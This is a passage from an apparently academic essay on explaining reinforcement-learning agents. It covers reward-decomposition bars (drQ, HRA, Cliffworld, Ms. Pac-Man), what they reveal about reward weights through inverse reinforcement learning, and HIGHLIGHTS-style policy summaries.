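drQ goes back to Kok and Vlassis (2004), in *Sparse Cooperative Q-Learning*, who wanted several agents to learn coordinated behaviour, for example predators chasing prey. Juozapaitis and colleagues put reward components in place of the agents and proved that the bars come out right:

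$$Q^{t}_c(s,a)\;\longrightarrow\;Q^{\pi^*}_c(s,a)\quad\text{with probability 1, for every } c,\ s\ \text{and } a.$$

The left side is the learned value after *t* updates, and π* is the best policy for the total reward. The theorem applies if the agent keeps a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action, and if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. The agent must update every entry infinitely often. Its learning rates must add up to infinity, so that it can overcome any bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise averages out.

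Adding up the drQ updates for all components gives an ordinary Q-learning update for the total, because *a′* is the action with the highest total. The totals therefore converge for the usual reasons. Convergence is harder to prove for the components, because the standard proof requires every update to shrink the error by at least a fixed proportion, and a component's update may not do that while the best overall action is still changing. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the shrinking does begin after a finite number of updates. This is probably because the totals are by then accurate enough to settle which action is best in each state, so each component only has to estimate its value under a policy that no longer changes.

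When policies tie exactly for best, there may be no single correct breakdown, even though the total has one correct value. If the gold and the treasure in the invented case were both worth 10, there would be two best policies, and waiting would be worth 9 under both. The 9 points would be in the gold bar under one policy and in the treasure bar under the other.

Another condition is that every component receives the full state. Laroche and colleagues proved in 2017 that this way of looking ahead then leads to the best overall policy. If a component receives only its own part of the state, such as the agent's position and one fruit, it lacks the information to determine which action will have the highest total, and the guarantee no longer holds. This condition conflicts with the original reason for splitting rewards, because much of the efficiency gain in HRA comes from restricting each component's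 input. Laroche and colleagues never saw the method fail to converge in their experiments, but an observer who wants to trust the bars would do better to give every component the whole state.

### Cliffworld

Few environments are small enough for researchers to check the bars directly. Juozapaitis and colleagues built one, a grid called Cliffworld with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and earns 10 for gold, 1 for the upper treasure and 15 for the lower treasure. It also loses points for meeting the monster. The episode ends when the agent falls off a cliff, reaches a treasure or meets the monster. The best route avoids the monster and goes around and along a range of cliffs to the lower treasure.

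The researchers trained agents with HRA and with network versions of the other two methods, drDQN and drDSARSA. These work like a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that stores past steps in a memory, learns from random samples of them, and takes its look-ahead values from a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. At intervals during training, they used the known rules of the grid to compute the exact component Q-values for each agent's current policy, then measured the average gap between those and the agent's own values.

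The gap fell to nearly zero for drDQN and drDSARSA, and both found the best route. HRA did not find the best route, and its gap stayed large. Results were similar in a version of the grid with random slips in movement.

This is good evidence about the update rules, but it doesn't show much about deep networks. Each component in Cliffworld had a linear network whose input marked the agent's current cell. Such a network is effectively a table, so drDQN was working close to the conditions of the theorem. The small gap for drDSARSA is more surprising, because the agent took a random action on a tenth of its moves, while the exact values were for a policy without exploration. The errors may have been larger in the cells next to the cliffs, since an average over the whole grid can't show that the chart for any one cell is accurate.

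HRA's failure is easiest to see in the cell directly below a treasure. Moving up would have collected the treasure, but the HRA agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its treasure bars were about the same height for all four actions, but the three actions that didn't end the episode each had an extra bar for gold. As in the invented case, HRA had learned the gold value as if the agent would go to the gold after bumping into the wall, and the treasure value as if it would step up to the treasure. The discount factor was 0.99, so one step of delay took only 1 per cent off the treasure, at most 0.15 points, and even a small predicted gold reward outweighed that loss.

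The bar for gold correctly explains why the agent walked into the wall, even though the agent never collected this gold. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the fault by looking at that bar. A false forecast that the agent acts on is about the most useful thing a breakdown can contain for someone debugging the agent, but it is badly misleading for someone who wants to know what the agent will do next.

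HRA also failed at Lunar Lander, where its policy got steadily worse during training. In a state just before a crash, the agent preferred doing nothing to firing its main engine, and the reasons shown in the RDX were lower fuel use, less speed and less tilting. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute this to the same cause, HRA's separate optimisation of each component.

### Penalties with positive bars

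The HRA lander also had very large positive bars for some components that the researchers describe as pure penalties, such as the one for speed. They traced this to Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. Adam adapts its step size during training, and early on this could push a penalty's value slightly above zero. Each update uses the agent's own estimate of the next state's value, so a positive error in one state can spread to the states before it and grow. Nobody would have noticed this in an agent with a single total, because positive totals are normal.

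Speed may not be the best example. The lander's usual shaping reward gives the agent points for slowing down, so the speed bar can be positive without any error, depending on how the researchers modified the simulator. A positive bar for fuel or crashing would be a clear mistake, because the agent can never earn points for either.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, did find this mistake in the crash bar. They trained a lander with a different algorithm, and once it had learned to land, its crash forecasts wavered around zero and were sometimes positive. The problem was worst when they cut the memory of past steps from a million to 20,000. To correct it, they capped the crash component's learning target at zero and penalised the network for any positive prediction. This kept the forecasts negative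 but had no effect on how well the agent learned to land, so an agent can evidently fly well even when the bar has the wrong sign.

A sign check is easy to run, but it misses any error that leaves the sign correct. MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the bars with the rewards the agent went on to receive. Most components matched well, but the landing bar stayed flat over the last moments of an episode, when it should have been rising. The simulator waits for many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so the network had no information about how close the reward was. The researchers added an input that counted the time since the craft had stopped moving, and trained new forecasts for the same policy. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the typical error fell from 5.61 points to 1.05, and the correlation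 between forecast and outcome rose from 0.52 to almost 1.

No choice of *a′* would have fixed that, because the information wasn't in the state. Rare events cause similar problems. In Ant, a simulation of a four-legged robot, episodes seldom end early, so the agent has few examples to learn from. When one does, all future rewards and penalties stop at once, and every component's value changes abruptly. MacGlashan and colleagues found very large prediction errors here and much worse performance than without decomposition. They suggest that an agent that predicts a single total is less affected because its rewards for moving forward and its penalties for effort partly cancel out. If so, a total can be reasonably accurate even when its components are not.

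### When a separate network picks the action

All the agents so far choose by comparing totals. Many robots can't compare every action's total, because an action such as the force on each joint can take infinitely many values. They often use an actor-critic method, in which an actor network picks the action and a critic network estimates Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output per reward component and train the actor to pick actions with higher totals.

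In an agent like this, the values in the bars influence the choice only through past training. Hiding a component at the moment of decision, as *Strategy Masking* does, would not change the choice, because the actor doesn't use the critic's values when it acts. The actor can also lag behind the critic. If the critic has just learned that an action is dangerous, the crash bar may already be long while the actor still picks that action. The chart would then show good reasons against the action, and no combination of bars would explain why the agent chose it.

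The link between the critic and the actor is even weaker in methods that train the actor on the rewards it received instead of the critic's estimates. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as one limitation of their approach. The critic's forecasts might still be excellent, but they would be closer to an outside description of the agent than to its reasons for acting.

Their version of soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm of this type, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. This bonus needs its own bar, or the bars will not add up to the total that the actor was trained to raise. The critic also evaluates a policy that picks its actions partly at random, while the researchers tested the agent with the randomness removed, which is the same mismatch as in drSARSA.

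Soft actor-critic keeps two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to guard against overestimation. When MacGlashan and colleagues took the lower estimate for each component separately, the totals came out too low (HRA's inequality in reverse) and the agent performed worse. Taking all the component values from the critic with the lower total worked better.

### The agents in the Pacman and highway studies

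Septon and colleagues write that an agent's component values "reflect its true decision-making policy", but they trained their agents with Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) and updated each component individually.

The claim correctly describes how the agents chose. Each agent added up the values behind its bars and took the action with the highest total. But this doesn't support the claim as a description of what the agents would go on to do and earn. For example, the Good Citizen gets 8 points for the right-most lane and 3 for a lane change. On an empty road with a discount factor of 0.9, its right-lane bar could approach 80 points, the value of staying in that lane forever, and its lane-change bar could approach 30, the value of changing lanes at every step. A car that settles in the right-most lane will earn close to the 80 and almost none of the 30.

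The order of the bars matches the agent's priorities in this example, which may be why the bars helped participants name what the agents preferred despite the inflated values. In Ms. Pac-Man, the order could also be wrong. The blue-ghost bar shows what the agent could earn if it only hunted ghosts from the next step on, so it could be tall for an agent that hardly ever hunts them. The bar for dying is calculated as if the agent will only try to stay alive, which makes the maze look safer than it is for an agent busy eating pills.

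The participants' instructions described the sum of the bars as a prediction of Pacman's future score. This is correct for drQ, but the HRA sum is too high whenever the components favour different actions.

Septon and colleagues compared highway-driving agents with and without reward decomposition and found that they earned similar rewards. This shows that decomposition did not harm the driving, but it does not show whether the bars were accurate. They also recorded 2,000 simulated drives and 1,000 games of Pacman to select states for their study. They could have averaged the discounted rewards of each type that followed similar states in those recordings and compared the averages with the bars, to get at least a rough idea of how far off the forecasts were.

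## Why does one breakdown not show what the agent prefers in general?

Assume from now on that every bar is accurate, so that it correctly forecasts what the agent will earn under its own policy. Each bar is still the product of two quantities, and only one of them comes from the reward function. If a component pays a fixed number of points for each event of one kind, then

$$Q_c(s,a)=w_c\times n_c(s,a).$$

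Here *w*<sub>c</sub> is the reward weight, and *n*<sub>c</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted number of such events if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. For a component whose reward is proportional to an amount, such as distance covered, *n*<sub>c</sub> is the expected discounted amount. MacGlashan and colleagues prove that a weight can be factored out of a Q-value in this way because the weight is constant across steps.

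The weight is the same in every state, but the count depends on what the agent can still reach from its current state, and how soon. A chart shows only the weight multiplied by the count, so a bar of 60 could stand for 60 pills at 1 point each or three ghosts at 20 points each.

### One agent, two charts

In an invented maze game similar to Pacman, a pill earns 1 point and a ghost earns 20. The table shows the bars for the agent's chosen action early in a level and near the end.

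| Moment | Expected pills | Expected ghosts | Pill bar | Ghost bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Late | 5 | 1 | 5 | 20 |

The counts are discounted. With γ = 0.99, an agent that ate one pill on every step would have to eat about 91 pills to reach a discounted count of 60.

The early and late charts are both correct, and they describe the same agent with the same reward function and policy. A ghost is worth 20 pills throughout, but fewer pills are left to eat in the late chart. A reader might conclude from the early chart alone that the agent values pills three times as much as ghosts, or from the late chart alone that it values ghosts four times as much as pills.

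Comparing two actions doesn't remove the problem. An RDX cancels whatever the two actions have in common, but each difference is still a weight multiplied by a difference in counts:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=w_c\,\big[n_c(s,a_1)-n_c(s,a_2)\big]$$

Suppose the agent comes to a fork early in the level. Going left brings 8 more pills than going right, but lowers the expected number of ghosts by 0.3. The reward differences are +8 and −6, so the agent goes left. At a fork near the end of the level, going left brings only 2 more pills and lowers the expected number of ghosts by the same 0.3. The differences are +2 and −6, so the agent goes right. Each RDX correctly explains its own choice, but the first would suggest that the agent prefers pills and the second that it prefers ghosts.

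### When the cheapest item comes first

The number of opportunities can outweigh the reward weights in real agents too. The Ms. Pac-Man agent pursued normal pills because there were so many of them. Septon and colleagues ranked its preferences as normal pills, then power pills, then blue ghosts, which is the reverse of their order by points.

The researchers multiplied each reward component by a factor to get agents with other priorities. The table shows the resulting value of each event next to the order of preference they gave each agent.

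| Agent | Normal pill | Power pill | First blue ghost | Death | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | −10 | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power Pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Power pills, then normal pills and ghosts equally |
| Blue Ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | −0.1 | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

The order of the points doesn't match the order of preference in any row. For example, the Blue Ghost agent earned five times as many points for a power pill as for a normal pill, but the researchers ranked normal pills higher among its preferences. The agent that most preferred power pills earned as much for one as for 500 normal pills. A smaller ratio might have been enough to produce that preference, but the game's own ratio of five was not.

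(Each further ghost in a row earns more than the last, so the ghost component has no single weight. The formula still works if a 40-point ghost counts as two 20-point ghosts.)

The first blue ghost was worth 2,000 normal pills to the Blue Ghost agent, yet Septon and colleagues report only a small difference between its Q-values for the two components. Nobody could work out from two bars of similar height that one event was worth 2,000 times as much as the other. If those Q-values include the multiplication, the agent must have forecast roughly 2,000 times as many normal pills as ghosts. However, these agents learned with HRA, so their forecasts are not reliable counts of what they went on to eat.

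### What a choice shows about the weights

An observer who knows the counts can learn something about the weights by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose a driving agent takes an action that gains 2 units of speed and loses 1 unit of safety. These are amounts of speed and safety, before the reward function turns them into points. Leaving exact ties aside, the choice shows that

$$2w_{\text{speed}}-w_{\text{safety}}>0,$$

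so the safety weight is less than twice the speed weight. It is tempting to conclude that the agent cares more about speed than about safety, but the choice doesn't show that. In another state, the agent refuses to give up 1 unit of safety for 1 unit of speed. This shows that the safety weight is greater than the speed weight. Together the two choices put the safety weight somewhere between one and two times the speed weight.

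If the observer started by treating every pair of weights between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the first choice would rule out a quarter of the pairs. The second would rule out another half of the original pairs, leaving a quarter. Some choices rule out nothing new. For example, if the agent gives up 1 unit of safety for 4 of speed, the safety weight must be less than four times the speed weight, which the observer already knew.

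Working backwards from behaviour to rewards is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is the best one. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that are weighted sums. If the agent chooses action *a* in state *s*, then for every other action *b*,

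$$\sum_{c} w_c\,\big[n_c(s,a)-n_c(s,b)\big]\ge 0.$$

Each inequality divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out one side. The weights that could explain a whole policy are those that satisfy the inequalities for every state and every rejected action.

How much an observer learns depends on which state they see. Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid of six cells, one of them grey, with an exit at the top left. The agent loses points in every cell, and it loses so many in the grey cell that it goes around it even from the top right corner. They show one path that avoids the grey cell but starts elsewhere. An observer can infer from this path that neither colour earns points and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A path from the top right corner would have narrowed down the weights as much as the complete policy does,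 probably because avoiding the grey cell from there requires a detour. The detour would make no sense if the agent lost the same number of points on both colours.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* turns demonstrations into inequalities of this kind to teach people what a robot's reward function contains. One example in this 2026 paper is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to choose between taking a shorter path and keeping its distance from furniture. One demonstration might teach a person about that trade-off, but not about trade-offs the robot didn't face.

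The size of the remaining region is a natural measure of the observer's uncertainty, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the region's volume for this purpose. Brown and Niekum point out that the volume can fall to zero while the observer is still uncertain. If the observer learns that two actions are exactly equally good, the inequality becomes an equation and the region becomes flat, so it has no volume. With three or more components, though, many different ratios between the weights can still fit everything the observer has seen.

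A chart in points doesn't give the counts that these inequalities need. Suppose the driving agent's RDX shows +2 for speed and −1 for safety. The agent may have gained 2 units of speed worth 1 point each, or a fifth of a unit worth 10 points each. The observer can see that speed outweighed safety in this choice, and by how much, but not what the agent would do if the options traded speed against safety in different proportions.

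### What a complete record would leave open

Even watching what the agent does in every state wouldn't fully determine its reward function, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero and every policy is equally good. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also doesn't change the agent's choices.

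In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains for different kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. If the evidence is the set of best actions in every state, one can construct an alternative reward function by assigning each state any value, then setting rewards so that the best actions reach exactly that value and every other action falls short of it by any amount. The best actions stay the same, so an observer watching the agent can't tell the two reward functions apart. In particular, they can't tell whether a rejected action was one point worse or a thousand.

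A breakdown does show that margin, so it contains information that a choice alone does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete Q-function, with a value for every action in every state, leaves much less ambiguity than a policy does. The reason is that one can subtract the future from it:

$$R_c(s,a)=Q_c(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big]$$

The theorem is about the total, but the same subtraction works for each component. In the invented maze, suppose the pill bar is 60 in one state and 59.6 in the next, and the move between them involves no chance. With γ = 0.99, the pill reward for that step was 60 − 0.99 × 59.6, or about 1 point. If the agent ate one pill on that step, the observer can work out that a pill is worth about 1 point. An observer can therefore learn a weight from two consecutive charts and a record of what happened between them, even though neither chart alone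 is enough.

Even a full set of charts can leave the reward function ambiguous when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching A and nothing for reaching B gives the same Q-values as a reward of 5 for reaching either. If someone changed the maze so that the action always led to A, the action would be worth 10 under the first reward function and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can leave the inferred reward completely unconstrained wherever the new environment responds to an action differently from the old one. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and the action.

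Evidence from several environments can help narrow down an agent's reward function. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an observer studies an agent across many tasks. The agent has one fixed but unknown reward function, and each task adds a known reward to it. A single task leaves infinitely many possibilities for the unknown function, but if two candidates lead to the same best policies in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant added to every state. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments, because most kinds of evidence from a single environment leave similar ambiguities.

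Agents that behave identically can also have different charts. Suppose two agents follow the same best policy, but the designer trained one with exact potential-based shaping. That agent's chart has an extra shaping bar, which has the same value for every action. An observer comparing the two charts might conclude that the agents have different priorities, although they would make the same choice in every state.

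### One set of bars, one trained policy

The count *n*<sub>c</sub> depends on everything the agent does after the action, and therefore on the policy it has learned. This makes it risky to use a breakdown to predict what would happen if the rewards changed. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because the component forecasts apply only to the policy the agent learned, and changing the weights doesn't show what to expect once the agent has learned a new policy for those weights.

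Suppose the designer of the invented maze game raises the value of a pill from 1 point to 5. Recalculating the early chart is easy, because the counts stay the same as long as the policy does. If the designer then retrains the agent, the counts change as well:

| Policy and rewards | Expected pills | Expected ghosts | Pill bar | Ghost bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, old rewards | 60 | 1 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
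| Old policy, new rewards | 60 | 1 | 300 | 20 | 320 |
| Retrained policy, new rewards | 70 | 0.2 | 350 | 4 | 354 |

The retrained agent has almost stopped chasing ghosts because it now earns more by spending that time on pills. This behaviour would have earned only 74 points under the old rewards, so the original agent was right to avoid it. The ghost bar falls from 20 to 4, although a ghost is worth as much as before. Someone who saw only the first and last charts could easily think the designer had cut the reward for ghosts.

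The recalculated total of 320 is still a useful lower limit. The agent could keep its old policy, so the best policy for the new rewards must earn at least that much. But the old chart doesn't show how the agent would earn any more than 320.

MacGlashan and colleagues also developed a measure, called influence, of how strongly each component affects a decision. Ideally, one would remove a component from the reward function, find the best policy without it, and measure how much the agent's action changes, but that would mean solving the whole problem again for every component. In practice, they keep the current policy and its Q-values and compare the directions in which training would adjust the agent's action with and without the component. A component with a very large bar can have almost no influence, as with the delivery robot's arrival bar.

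The influence of individual rewards changed as agents learned, even though the reward weights stayed constant. In ten training runs with the lander, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, which suggests that the agents first learned to avoid crashing. The reward for landing had little effect on the earliest decisions. In a harder task, where a two-legged robot walks over obstacles, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, when the agent mostly stood still. Once the agent could walk, the reward for moving forward had more influence.

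A claim such as "this agent cares most about not falling" would therefore have been reasonable for the early version of the walker but wrong for the later one, even though both had the same reward function. The claim can also become wrong within a single run, because the trained walker's dominant reward changes as it meets obstacles.

The researchers also tried changing a weight during training, starting the penalty for falling at a hundredth of its usual size and gradually raising it to its full value. The agents made more forward progress early in training than agents with a constant penalty. A recalculated chart can't predict this kind of change, because the lower penalty helped by letting the agents learn to behave differently.

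A new environment can change the counts even if the agent and its rewards stay the same. Moving the maze agent to a level with few pills would immediately shorten its pill bar, if the network's forecasts were still accurate there. If the new level also had different rules, such as ghosts that stayed blue for much less time, the old network's forecasts would probably be wrong, and the observer would need new forecasts before interpreting the chart.

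### Would publishing the reward weights settle it?

One could object that this is a problem of missing information. If the charts hide the weights, the designer can print them next to the bars.

Knowing the reward weights would help an observer interpret the bars. If a pill is worth 1 point and a ghost 20, the observer can divide the early bars of 60 and 20 by those weights and learn that the agent expects 60 pills and one ghost. The observer would then see that the pill bar is tall because there are many pills.

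The weights still don't show what the agent usually does. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, someone who ranked the unmodified rewards by size would have expected the agent to prefer ghosts to pills. As with the racing agent, usual behaviour also depends on how often the agent meets each kind of situation, which a list of weights doesn't include.

Weights are also hard to compare unless their units are comparable. Suppose a driving agent earns 1 point for each metre per second of speed. If the designer measures speed in kilometres per hour instead, the same reward function has a speed weight of about 0.28. The agent's behaviour and the bars in its breakdown stay the same, but the speed weight may now be lower than another weight it used to exceed. We can't say definitely whether an agent gives "more weight" to speed or to comfort until someone decides how much of each to compare.

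The objection succeeds in an idealised case. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) wanted a short "driver's test" to check whether a robot's policy is one of the best under a human's reward function. They prove that the human can verify this exactly by asking once for the robot's reward weights. The proof assumes that the robot always takes an action that is best under its own reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the human also knows. They also show that a human who can only ask the robot what it would do in various states can't verify exact agreement.

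For such a robot, an observer with a simulator of its environment could work out what it would do in any state, except where actions tie. But they would have to find the best policy and then examine how it behaves, which takes far more work than reading a list of weights. The driver's test avoids that work because it checks only whether the robot does well by the human's standards. The human may still not know how often a robot that passes will brake for a pedestrian.

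The rationality assumption is also too strong for many trained agents. The HRA agent in Cliffworld kept walking into a wall when it could have stepped onto a treasure. Its reward weights were correct and simple, but anyone who assumed that it acted on them rationally would have predicted that it would take the treasure. An agent can fail to maximize its reward because of its learning algorithm, its network or too little training, so its weights are a better description of what the designer rewarded than of what the agent learned to do.

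### Do the impossibility theorems for feature attribution apply?

Related results concern feature attribution methods, which divide a model's prediction among its *inputs*. For example, if a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, such a method gives each input, such as income or credit score, a share of that 20 per cent. People often use these shares to guess how the prediction would change if an input changed.

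Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail badly for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

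The proof constructs a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the applicant, such as a risk that rises with the credit score, with any chosen share for the credit score. It does this by adjusting the model's output far from the applicant, among the comparison cases, until the share has the chosen value. A model in which the risk falls with the credit score can have the same share, so someone who sees only the share can't tell the two models apart. In the worst case, any rule they use to detect an effect will catch real effects no more often than it raises false alarms, which is no better than guessing.

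The theorem applies only to types of model flexible enough to contain these constructions, and ordinary neural networks usually are. The methods might still work better on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the example sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

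These theorems do not directly apply to reward breakdowns. A bar doesn't depend on a baseline, and the total is a plain sum of the bars. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their result, because most attribution methods describe those correctly. For any agent that picks the action with the highest total, the breakdown shows exactly what the agent would choose if one action's fuel value were 5 points lower in this state.

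*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is also of limited relevance here. It proves that no ranking of input features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Two kinds of reward, such as those for power pills and blue ghosts, may also tend to arrive together, but the reward function labels each separately, so it is clear which bar each belongs in.

One chart is not enough to predict an agent's choices in other states. Each component Q-value is a function of the state, often computed by a flexible neural network, and the chart gives its value in only one state, so two agents can agree there and differ elsewhere. Suppose a second agent plays the invented maze game, but gets 3 points per pill instead of 1 and still loses 20 per ghost. It plays less well than the first agent and expects only 20 pills and one ghost, so its early chart also shows bars of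 60 and 20. Both agents then reach a fork where going left brings 4 more pills and, on average, 0.3 more ghosts. The differences are +4 and −6 for the first agent, which goes right, and +12 and −6 for the second, which goes left.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. This advice applies here better than their theorems do, but following it can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, with ten input features, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect more than 90 per cent of real effects without any false alarms. For the maze agent, a tester could set up many forks with different numbers of pills on the left and the same 0.3 ghosts at stake on the right. If the first agent's forecasts are accurate, it will switch from right to left once the left path offers more than 6 extra pills. The tester would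 also have to record how often each kind of fork occurs in ordinary play, since an agent with that threshold will mostly eat pills in a full maze and mostly chase ghosts in an empty one.

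## What do global explanations show, and what do they leave out?

A tester could build a global explanation of the maze agent by hand, setting up its forks one at a time and counting how often each kind comes up in ordinary play. This takes too long for most agents, so researchers instead show people a few selected clips of the agent, fit a simpler model to its policy, or combine the breakdowns of many states into a few numbers.

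### Picking the clips

People could simply watch the agent play. But a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour, and viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens, as Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short policy summary instead, much as sports scouts cut together a video of a player's best-known moments. It gives each state an importance score:

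$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state is important if the worst action there would cost the agent much more reward than the best one. With the settings that Amir and Amir used for Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the agent through 50 simulated games and keep a running record of its last 40 steps.
2. At each step, calculate the importance of the current state.
3. Add the state to the summary if the summary has fewer than five clips. If it is full, add the state only if it is more important than the least important one there, and drop that one.
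4. Ten steps later, save the running record as the clip, so that viewers see what led up to the state and what followed.
5. After adding a state, consider no others for 50 steps, so that clips don't overlap.

Because of the last rule, the summary doesn't always contain the five most important states. Suppose a ghost closes in on Pac-Man over 30 steps. The first state that scores high enough starts a clip that ends ten steps later, and the chase is over before the algorithm can add another state.

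The five clips may also be nearly identical, for example five narrow escapes from a ghost. To add variety, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead describes a method that looks for a set of clips that are as far apart as possible, measured by how different the states look or how much time passed between them.

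The simplest alternative is to draw clips at random from the agent's play, so that common states come up most often. This represents ordinary behaviour fairly but usually misses rare events. If one clip in a hundred contains a narrow escape, five random clips have about a 5 per cent chance of including one. HIGHLIGHTS would probably include several, and the viewer couldn't tell that they were rare. Amir and Amir recognise this problem and recommend that summaries show users how likely each state is.

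### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which agent they would want to play for them, earning a small bonus if they picked the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with random clips, and about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were misleading, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

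In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS had a clear advantage over random clips only when people compared the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. A second experiment with 48 people found an advantage for all three pairs. It also found that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped people with the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training.

People were not good judges of how much they had learned. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think they have seen enough because they don't know what was left out.

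These experiments tested whether people could tell which agent played better, not whether they could tell what an agent would give up to get something else. The importance score is not well suited to showing these trade-offs.

### Important states and close decisions

The gap between the best and worst action can be large even when the agent has no real decision to make. The table shows two invented states with three actions each.

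| State | Best | Second best | Worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe exits, one ghost | 50 | 49 | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| One good exit, two poor ones | 50 | 35 | 34 | 16 | 15 |

In the first state, the agent only has to avoid the ghost, and it hardly matters which of the other exits it takes. In the second, it has to take one particular action. Amir and Amir concede that their score may make little sense when there are many actions, because an agent would never consider the worst one. Septon and colleagues kept this score for their highway agents but used the gap between the best and second-best actions for Pacman.

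Both scores use total Q-values, so a large conflict between reward components can go unnoticed. The delivery robot gave up 7 points on some components to gain 9 on others, but the totals for the two actions were 51 and 49. If those were the only actions available, the state would have an importance of 2 under either score and would probably never appear in a summary.

Close decisions like this one are the most informative about an agent's priorities. With the same 0.3 ghosts at stake on the right, the maze agent turns left when the left path offers more than 6 extra pills. A fork with 7 extra pills has an importance of 1, and a fork with 30 has an importance of 24. HIGHLIGHTS would choose the fork with 30, but agents with very different reward weights would all turn left there. An observer would learn much more about how the agent trades ghosts against pills from the fork with 7.

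The score also depends on the agent's forecasts. If an agent has not learned that a corridor is dangerous, its Q-values there will be similar for every action, and the summary will leave the corridor out. Amir and Amir mention that weak agents may fail to recognise important states, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. The agents in the Pacman and highway studies learned with HRA, whose totals can be too high, so the inflated values affected both which states participants saw and the bars shown for those states.

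Agents are also hard to compare through their summaries. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in their most important states, so their summaries can look similar even if one is much more capable. If the summaries show different states, a viewer can't tell how each agent would have acted in the states shown for the other. The paper proposes summarising the states where the two agents disagree.

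Saulières describes other selection rules. One shows milestones the agent tries to reach, and another generates new states to meet a goal the user sets, which the agent may never have visited. Under any of these rules, a clip of the agent swerving doesn't show why it swerved, and more clips of swerves may not explain it either.

### How people fill in the gaps

A summary shows only a tiny share of the states an agent can meet, so viewers have to work out what the agent would do in the rest. They might infer the agent's reward function and use it to plan, which is inverse reinforcement learning, or they might find the most similar example and expect the same action, which is a form of imitation learning. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked whether a summary works better when the method used to choose its examples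 matches the one the viewer uses to predict the agent's actions.

A summary of an agent's behavior can be designed for viewers who infer its rewards or for viewers who imitate its actions. For the first group, Brown and Niekum's method looks for a small set of demonstrations that narrows down the reward weights as much as the whole policy does. For the second, the summary can use the examples from which a similarity-based model best predicts the remaining actions. In tests where computer models stood in for viewers, matching the summary to the viewer's approach usually gave by far the best predictions.

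They then tested 147 people in two settings. One was a grid of coloured tiles, where the agent's reward depended on the colour. The other was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent used six blood measurements to decide whether to give each of two drugs. They disguised the medical names so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each person studied a summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

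| Setting | Summary for imitation | Summary for inferring rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% |

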